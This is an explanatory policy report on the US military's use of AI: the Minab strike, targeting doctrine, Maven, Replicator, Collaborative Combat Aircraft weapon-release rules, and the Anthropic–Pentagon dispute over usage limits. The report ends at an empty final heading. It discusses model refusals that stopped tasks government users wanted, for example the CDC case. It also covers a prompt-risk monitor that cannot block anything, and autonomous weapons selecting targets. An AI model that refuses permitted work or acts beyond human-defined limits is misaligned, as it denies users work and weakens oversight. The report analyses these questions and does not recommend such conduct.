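Klare writes that it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". RUSI also attributes the strike to faulty old data, which it calls a human failure, and suggests that cuts to the offices that work to prevent civilian harm made this failure worse. It infers from how the military now works that AI tools almost certainly helped with some part of the attack, such as tracking the target or choosing the weapon.

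However, according to Klare's summary of Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list and human supervision was inadequate. If so, software helped pass the error along but did not create it. Klare's own caution about AI's role suggests this needs confirmation.

The evidence supports blaming outdated records and the people who failed to check them. It does not show that AI mistook a school for a barracks. The strike is also consistent with the official assurance that humans make the decisions, because a person could have mistakenly approved the target, as the captain of the Vincennes did in 1988. That assurance is about who decides, and the Minab strike is a reason to ask how much that person knew.

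### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the common guidance that the services follow when they plan and fight. The new version gives AI a larger part in designating targets. The public learned of the change only on 25 June, when Bloomberg described internal documents. *US Pentagon sees a broader role of AI for setting military targets* (Newsquawk, 2026) confirms that date. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarised the story in French the next day.

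The most discussed phrase is "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, describes this as a development from today's systems with a "human in the loop" and concludes that this change ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger.

That may be right, but it depends on what "actions" means. An AI system initiates an action when it sends a drone back for a second look, and also when it fires a missile. The doctrine would describe a fairly modest change in how staffs gather information if it covers only actions like the first, but something like Patriot's automatic mode if it also covers the second.

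Hegseth's statement and the doctrine can both be true, because his statement was about the present and the doctrine, at least as Newsquawk's headline words it, is about "the future". Cooper's "always" is harder to reconcile with the doctrine. If the actions include strikes, people would watch the machine make the final decision instead of making it themselves, and Cooper's assurance would no longer describe American policy.

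Even under a new doctrine, Directive 3000.09 would require senior review before the military could use a weapon that selected and attacked targets on its own, unless an exemption applied. The review would not cover changes to earlier steps in targeting, such as software that starts building a target list before anyone asks for one.

Zaza Tsotniashvili, the Georgian professor who commented on the Senate's draft law, told Small Wars Journal that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise Pentagon directives without Congress. Doctrine is at least as easy to change. The duty to notify Congress within 30 days covers the directive, while the new doctrine reached the public about two months late, through the press.

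### What the inspector general examined

The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* in 2022. The report covers four contracts and one research agreement that the project awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. Three contracts went to the company ECS Federal, one went to MORSE Corporation, and the research agreement went to Carnegie Mellon University.

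The evaluators found that officials had monitored all five properly, meeting the contractors every week, reviewing the finances in detail and checking how the algorithms performed in each round of testing. But the officials had improvised many of their methods and had not written them down. The inspector general warned that this raised the risk of lapses as the program grew and its staff changed.

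Before the report came out, the Maven team supplied a standard procedure, a description of who did what, and a guide to buying such software, and the inspector general closed that recommendation. A second recommendation, that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider adopting the team's methods more widely, was still open when the report appeared in January 2022.

The result was favourable, but the evaluators checked only whether the contractors delivered what they had promised, not what units did with the software afterwards. The contracts also predate Palantir's $480 million award by more than four years. An earlier evaluation of the project, from November 2019, might contain more about its use, but it is classified.

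In its reply to the inspector general, the acquisition office said that in this style of software development the requirements "are expected to evolve", and that the criteria for judging the work should evolve with them. This is sensible engineering, and close to what GAO now recommends for weapons. But if the plan changes every 90 days, an auditor can establish that the software matches the current plan and still not know whether it has gone beyond what anyone first intended.

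### What became of Maven's limits

The founding memo set no limit on Maven's function beyond its reference to intelligence work, so the program's growth from video to targeting did not break one. Public records are not enough to check whether later policy documents openly extended that remit. Cukor's remark about target selection was a forecast that no longer holds. Software now generates and ranks lists of targets, which is a large part of selecting them, and the Pentagon describes this openly.

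Google's assurance of non-offensive use cannot be checked for the period when the company took part in the project. The later airstrikes do not show whether the assurance was true, because Google had left by then.

The most important limit on the Maven Smart System is that people must make the final decision. Officials say they do, but the Pentagon has not released the records needed to check this, such as approval logs and the full text of the new doctrine. No public evidence shows a strike that nobody approved, but public records also cannot confirm that the limit held in Iran.

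## Replicator and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Project Maven moved targeting work from staff officers to software, but that software ran in headquarters, not on armed machines. Two other programs put autonomy into the machines. Replicator was a two-year effort to supply American forces with thousands of cheap drones. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that will fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. Both plans depended on autonomy from the start, because a fighter pilot can't steer several other aircraft by hand, and flying thousands of drones individually would take thousands of operators.

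The Air Force has said clearly that a person will make every decision to release a weapon from a CCA. The main public limit on Replicator was the looser standard in Directive 3000.09.

### Replicator's goal and what arrived

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 with a deadline of August 2025. She wanted large numbers of drones to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The drones would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing many of them. When the deadline came, a speaker at Brookings (2025) recalled that the drones could work in the air, on land, on water or underwater, alone or in swarms.

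The Pentagon confirmed that it had chosen AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 loitering munition, Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones, and Performance Drone Works' C-100 for Replicator. It also picked seven companies to work on software for autonomy and for commanding the drones. It asked to move $300 million within its 2023 budget to pay for the program, secured $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025.

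Hicks said the department would reveal more "at a time and place and manner of our choosing". Flying's *DOD Confirms First Batch of Replicator Drone Deliveries* noted that when she confirmed the first deliveries, she did not specify which systems had arrived, how many, or who had them. By the deadline, troops had received hundreds of systems instead of thousands, according to current and former officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract. The exact number is classified, The Washington Times (2025) reported, so the public cannot check it. Missing the target was a failure of production and purchasing and has no bearing on whether people kept control of the weapons.

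Directive 3000.09 applied to Replicator's armed drones whether or not officials promised it would, but it did not cover the unarmed ones. Five months after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service still listed Replicator's consistency with the directive as an issue for Congress to examine. Some members had struggled to get information about the systems and how forces would use them.

The software is harder to judge than the drones. One official expected the second round of selections to focus on software that would let systems work together "to create lethal effects". If an operator marks six missile launchers and twelve drones divide the launchers among themselves, the drones are still semi-autonomous weapons. If the operator instead sends them into a valley to look for launchers, they would need senior review. Much of the software could be the same in both cases, and a purchase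 notice would not show how a unit used it.

### From a drone initiative to a command

Responsibility for Replicator moved soon after the deadline. On 27 August 2025, Hegseth gave its counter-drone branch, which had begun in 2024, to Joint Interagency Task Force 401. By November, according to a Pentagon statement in The Washington Times (2025), the "entire" portfolio had moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command. This presumably excluded the counter-drone work, since the task force announced its first Replicator purchase in January 2026.

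The group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, an increase of 24,070 percent according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Much of the increase is probably relabeling, since a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request consolidates money for "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and upkeep. A fairer comparison is with the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The fiscal 2027 request is about four times that amount, although the two totals may not cover the same programs.

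All but $1 billion of the request depends on a reconciliation bill, which is separate from the annual spending acts. The Senate Appropriations Committee opposes using such one-time money for core priorities, according to its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Reconciliation can also make spending harder to follow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the 2025 reconciliation law came without the usual explanatory report linking its provisions to budget lines. If Congress omits that report again, outsiders may struggle to tell whether a sum bought more drones or new targeting software. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to restrict the group's funds, and the defence secretary's travel money, until the Pentagon submits reports that earlier defence acts required.

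Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, told reporters that the group was not "buying one set baseline" forever and described "incremental capability" that could change within weeks. Such frequent changes make sense for drones because an enemy adapts to them quickly. But an auditor can't measure requirements growth if the program never sets a baseline.

At the start of July 2026, Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned "offensive and defensive systems", Williams reported. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would both buy and use drones. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target date of 1 October 2027. The Senate committee had proposed a similar robotics command in June to handle joint training and doctrine, according to the Arms Control Association.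 It would also have a four-star commander, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*.

A memo of 30 November set nearer deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the two officials setting it up wrote that, if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could therefore assemble much of the command before Congress votes on it.

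These changes concern quantity, money and reporting lines. None of them transfers the choice of a target from a person to a machine, despite the word "autonomous" in the names. But larger numbers of drones can create pressure for autonomy. If 100 operators go from controlling 500 drones to 5,000, each handles fifty instead of five and has little time to examine any one target. The Pentagon can train more operators, for whom Hegseth has ordered new career paths, or let the software make more of the choices.

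### A jet with separately sold software

On 17 June 2026, the U.S. Air Force awarded CCA production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44. It bought the mission software under separate contracts, an approach it calls "software sold separately" in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Mission software controls tasks such as keeping formation, searching for targets and responding to a pilot's orders.

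The separation relies on a government-owned technical standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. Every supplier must comply with it so that one company's software can run on another company's aircraft. Six companies may compete for software licences over six years. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, won funding for the first of two six-month contests, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

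Buying this way lets the Air Force replace poor software without replacing the jet, and no manufacturer can hold it to one product. But the CCA's behaviour can also change without any visible change to the aircraft. A software update could give it a new way of choosing targets, whereas engineers who armed the Predator had to add missiles and wiring, and anyone near the runway could see the result.

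The payment terms could influence which updates suppliers write. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only for software that meets its crews' needs, taking into account their feedback and the software's performance in combat. This rewards suppliers for listening to users, but it might also reward software that attacks faster with less input from the pilot. The Air Force could prevent that by paying only for software that preserves the pilot's authority.

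Outsiders have had trouble learning even who writes the autonomy software. Officials said in July 2024 that five companies were working on it but withheld their names for security reasons. The trade press named two of them in September 2025, and the Air Force confirmed both nearly six months later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

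The June contracts cover only the first increment, or generation, of the CCA. A second increment could have a different airframe and still use the first one's software, since the common standard allows suppliers to move it between aircraft. Limits set by the first aircraft's hardware, such as the weapons it can carry, might no longer apply. The Air Force's rule on weapon release is broader because it refers to the CCA without naming an increment.

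### What the aircraft has done so far

Anduril's prototype, the YFQ-44A, began flight tests in October 2025. In February 2026 the Air Force started flying CCAs with inert weapons to check that the aircraft could carry them safely. It announced the first missile launch on 15 July. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the aircraft fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target. The test was useful evidence that the aircraft could release a missile on command, but weak evidence about how the software would behave among real aircraft.

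The production contracts came four weeks before that announcement. Aircraft will also come off the production line before the Air Force has chosen its main software supplier. Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the first Ohio-built Anduril jet was complete by the end of July. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* reported that the service was preparing in September to try CCAs in an exercise called Emerald Flag.

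The planned fleet has also grown in number, which is easy to follow in public. In June the Air Force wanted more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By September it was planning for at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). The Pentagon requested $2.58 billion for the program in fiscal 2027, and the House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House appropriators have all backed at least $2.4 billion.

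### Who decides to fire

In 2022, before the aircraft existed, officials said that a person would have to give approval before the drones could launch weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’* (2022). During the weapons-carriage tests, the Air Force said that a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions", but this assurance covered only development and testing (U.S. Air Force, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*).

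The U.S. Air Force used firmer wording in its July announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. It promised that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and said the decision to release a weapon belonged "exclusively" to a human operator. In the same announcement, however, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most critical weapons programs, said the CCA could carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

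UK Defence Journal reconciles the two statements by explaining that a person sets the parameters and authorises the attack, and the aircraft then performs parts of it. This reading is reasonable, but much depends on how wide the parameters are.

With narrow parameters, a pilot sees one enemy aircraft on a display, confirms that it is hostile and authorises an attack. The CCA then moves into position, times the shot and launches. Directive 3000.09 allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do all three. With wide parameters, the pilot authorises the CCA to attack any hostile aircraft it finds in a certain area for the next ten minutes. The machine would then be selecting the targets, though a spokesperson could still claim that the pilot had made the decision, much as a British minister treated every Phalanx shot as authorised by a person. At 900 kilometres an hour, an airliner or a friendly fighter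 could fly 150 kilometres in those ten minutes and enter an area that had been empty when the pilot agreed.

Current practice appears to be the narrow kind. Aerospace America, reporting on a panel about the program, says that operators confirm a target is hostile and authorise release, and that test teams require the software to ask permission. The magazine overstates the directive when it describes it as requiring humans to stay in control of lethal decisions. The CCA's rule is stricter than the directive, so the Air Force could drop the rule and still comply with Pentagon policy if the senior reviewers approved.

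A CCA used for some defensive tasks, such as shooting down missiles heading for an F-35, might qualify for the directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons. The Air Force would then break its promise without triggering a review.

### When the radio link fails

The main practical argument against the rule is that an enemy can jam drones. A jammed drone can turn back, finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, or pick a new target itself. If it may never pick a new target itself, an enemy can disarm it with a radio transmitter, probably when it is most needed. Ukraine's experience with jammed drones has made this a practical worry. In its July statement, the Air Force also promised that the operator keeps command and control "at all times", which would be impossible if a CCA lost contact.

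The argument is stronger for Replicator's small drones than for the CCA. A cheap drone far from its operator may lose contact for most of its flight. A CCA is meant to work near a crewed fighter, and a short, narrow radio beam is harder to jam than a long-distance link. The Air Force could also have a jammed CCA hold fire and accept some missed shots.

Supporters of more autonomy can reply that human control doesn't have to end when the radio link is lost. Before launch, a commander could restrict the drone to firing at one type of target, such as missile boats, within a chosen stretch of sea and a period of twenty minutes. The directive already requires weapons to respect limits of time and area, and a well-chosen area can protect civilians better than a hurried operator with a poor video image.

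This is a good answer to the charge that such a drone would be out of control, but it does not preserve the CCA's rule, because the commander would choose only a type of target and leave the machine to choose the individual boat. The machine could also misidentify its targets, as Patriot did in 2003. If the Air Force wants such bounded missions, it should publicly revise its promise instead of broadening the meaning of "pilot-defined parameters".

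### What outsiders could see

The table lists some changes that the Air Force could make to the CCA, from the least to the most serious.

| Change | Would it break the stated rule? | Where a trace might appear |
|---|---|---|
| More aircraft | No | Budgets and contract notices |
| Software finds targets and recommends attacks | No, though it expands autonomy | Test reports, if published |
| Software attacks one aircraft that the pilot has approved | No | Air Force announcements |
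| Software attacks any hostile aircraft in an approved area | Yes, on a strict reading | Senior review papers, normally secret |
| Software picks a new target after losing contact | Yes | Senior review papers, or a waiver notice to Congress |

The public record is most detailed about the changes that matter least to human control. A contract notice might name an update's supplier and price but is unlikely to list the situations in which the software needs human permission. GAO's 2026 annual review of major weapons has no individual assessment of the CCA. The Air Force could publish the conditions for weapon release without revealing tactics, and state whether each major software version changed them.

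Replicator would be harder to check. The Pentagon would cross the limit if it fielded any of the program's armed drones as autonomous weapons without the required senior review or a waiver. To tell whether it had, outsiders would need to know which software each drone carried and what its operators had to approve, but the Pentagon has not even released the number of drones.

Replicator's compliance with the directive therefore cannot be checked from public records. The Air Force says the CCA's rule has been followed so far, but the aircraft has not been in combat and its only announced missile launch used an inert missile. The rule's wording became stricter between February and July 2026, but it still rests mainly on public statements.

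## Usage limits set by AI companies

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain, and two federal courts have since ruled opposite ways on whether it could do so.

### What a supplier can see and stop

An AI company can set limits in a contract or a usage policy that the customer agrees to follow. If the customer breaks the terms, the company can sue or end the contract, but it first has to learn of the breach, which a military unit working on a classified network is unlikely to report.

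A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests. Refusals work even on networks the company cannot reach, but the model can base them only on the request and the accompanying data. If an officer asks it to rank ten vehicles as targets, the request may look the same whether a person will review the ranking or a drone will act on it at once. Training is therefore better at blocking a subject, such as nerve agents, than at enforcing a limit that depends on how the answer is used.

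A company's last option is to withdraw the service. It can close the customer's account if the software runs on its own cloud, but a copy on the customer's computers will keep working. Companies have the least control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

Anthropic can see very little of how Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security agencies, is used. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and it cannot alter a deployed model. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The court called the military usage policy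 "a purely contractual limit".

### Google and OpenAI loosen their rules

In June 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles under which the company would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The principles probably would not have excluded Maven, because the ban on weapons covered technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and software that labels video arguably has a different purpose.

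In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not mention weapons. In an accompanying post, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments with national security.

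OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then deleted that phrase while rewriting the policy, but kept a narrower ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer, and The Intercept, a news site, noticed the deletion. OpenAI said it wanted to allow work such as cybersecurity projects with the Pentagon's research agency.

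By July 2025, the Pentagon had awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Suppliers rarely enforce usage limits against military customers in public.

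Journalists with sources inside the Israeli military found the problem that Microsoft had missed. Smith said the company had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms.

Microsoft could stop providing the service because the data were on its own servers. This did not necessarily end the surveillance, since The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings elsewhere soon after the first story. Microsoft also kept its other work for the Israeli military.

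### Anthropic's two reserved uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support classified projects after 18 months of vetting, and their July 2025 agreement was to run for two years. Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial ones and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

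That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording from December until early March.

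Amodei objected to autonomous warfare mainly because he did not think Claude was reliable enough for it, given the harm a mistake might do. Better models could remove that objection, and he wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected to surveillance partly for a practical reason too, because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and testing the model could not resolve that objection.

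### From the Venezuela operation to the ultimatum

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the forces used Claude in the operation, though its role is not public. An Anthropic executive later raised the matter with a contractor, which media reports identified as Palantir. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working.

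The court records do not show what worried the executive. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael himself described it as clearly permitted under the contractor's terms. The episode damaged trust, but it is not evidence that the military broke a limit or that Anthropic tried to stop an operation.

Michael also had a more practical complaint. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an attack could reasonably object to needing a supplier's permission.

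On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that Hegseth's threats implied Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

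Amodei refused on 26 February.

### The designation and OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He gave the order at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to the military.

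OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", though these terms sound close to what Anthropic had asked for. OpenAI's published clause bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every shot, so the clause may prohibit very little. OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to the policy as it stood at signing, and that a later revision would not loosen the limit.

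OpenAI may have gained more technical control than Anthropic had. It planned to keep the models in the cloud, run its own safety software, and involve some of its security-cleared staff. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

Hegseth made his formal determination against Anthropic on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Michael. Michael had written the memo on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here". That week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

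### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws. Anthropic therefore had to challenge him in two courts, which it did on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
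| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August | Designation upheld by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |

Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war. Their decision did not undo Lin's order, because the two orders concerned different laws, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that it did.

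In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had retreated from its warning about hidden access to Claude and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and denied it a fair chance to respond first.

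She also doubted that they feared sabotage, because the government had kept discussing work with Anthropic. She cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model Mythos in April. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company "manipulates" its own product when it openly restricts it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. Under those definitions, Anthropic controls Claude in a way that can deny a function to the user, because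 it trains Claude to refuse some tasks.

*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the opinion by the AI news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the majority as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions made no difference. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic would shape each one in training.

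This answer is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot change a model already in use. The Pentagon could keep an old version whose behavior it knows, but that version would soon become outdated. The Pentagon could also test each new version before relying on it, as it already did, but tests can miss a refusal that only an unusual situation would trigger.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court's majority noted Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users wanted done. In one known example, from 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This example is weak evidence about military use because the agency is civilian and was using the ordinary commercial model.

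The majority also rejected the complaint about late notice, because Anthropic had later made its case to Hegseth and lost. The law required him to consider less intrusive measures, but the judges accepted that he could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. On free speech, they found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more AI regulation.

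Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

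The text supports both readings. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But nearly every commercial AI model refuses some requests, so the majority's definition could cover almost any supplier. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, while Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

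The two courts also disagreed about motive. Hegseth named a contract term and a deadline, and Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by signing, which favours the appeals court's account. His ban on unrelated business between contractors and Anthropic is much harder to explain as a response to a contract term, and fits better with Lin's finding of punishment. The D.C. Circuit's ruling concerned only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

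On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

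### Who should decide what a model is used for

Anthropic's usage limits are set by people nobody elected, whereas voters can replace a president and Congress can question a defence secretary. A commander also needs to know before an operation that the software will carry out any lawful order. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Katsas took seriously what he called the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Unclear terms make this problem worse. "Lethal autonomous warfare" is not a category in Directive 3000.09, and if someone built Claude into a missile-defence system like Patriot, Anthropic and the Pentagon might disagree about whether the system's automatic mode was allowed.

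Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or use AI in weapons without human involvement. If Parnell's denial was accurate, Anthropic's limits would have had little practical effect on the department. The department's objection was to letting a supplier set them.

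Anthropic's best argument for setting limits is that it knows how its models fail. Few people would accuse a maker of car brakes of taking control of aviation if it refused to sell them for aircraft. Restricting models to "lawful" uses is also a weak limit where there is little law. As of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the department can approve autonomous weapons under its own directive.

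The two sides are closer than their public statements suggest. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May that the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that takes the work and "reserves control over lawful military uses".

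Not buying Claude would not fully solve the Pentagon's problem, because a contractor could build Claude into a product that the military uses. The model's refusals would then affect an operation even though the department had no contract with Anthropic. That is a good reason to keep Claude out of such products, but not to stop contractors from using it for unrelated office work.

### What the White House memorandum changes

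On 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. Two days later President Trump signed NSPM-11, which extended much of the Pentagon's position to the other national security agencies. The memorandum bars companies from blocking, disabling or degrading AI systems on which American forces depend, and from materially modifying them without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must ensure this "through contractual clauses or other means".

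The clause clearly rules out a remote off switch. Unless officials agreed, it would also stop a supplier from updating a cloud model to refuse targeting questions. Its effect on a written usage policy is less clear. A contract term does not disable anything, and according to Lin's findings, Anthropic could not disable Claude Gov anyway. But a supplier might ask a court to enforce the term, and officials could describe that as preventing use.

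Outside readers expect the broader interpretation of the memorandum. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) treats it as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* gives a similar interpretation, but applies it only to companies that have repeatedly limited use.

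The memorandum's wording supports that qualification, so a single refusal during negotiations might not be enough. Agencies must end such contracts as far as the law allows, including those under which the company is only a subcontractor. They may do so "for default or for convenience". The government normally pays for work already done when it ends a contract for convenience, but a termination for default treats the supplier as at fault, and the government may charge it for the cost of a replacement.

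Agencies can make exceptions for purposes such as testing and sharing threat intelligence, which could let them keep using a model like Mythos for cyber defence. The White House also told agencies to bring in models from several suppliers quickly, and allowed them to customise commercial models themselves. Hegseth had already told Amodei that he had many other vendors. A supplier's refusal restricts the military less when that supplier is easier to replace.

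### What remains of supplier limits

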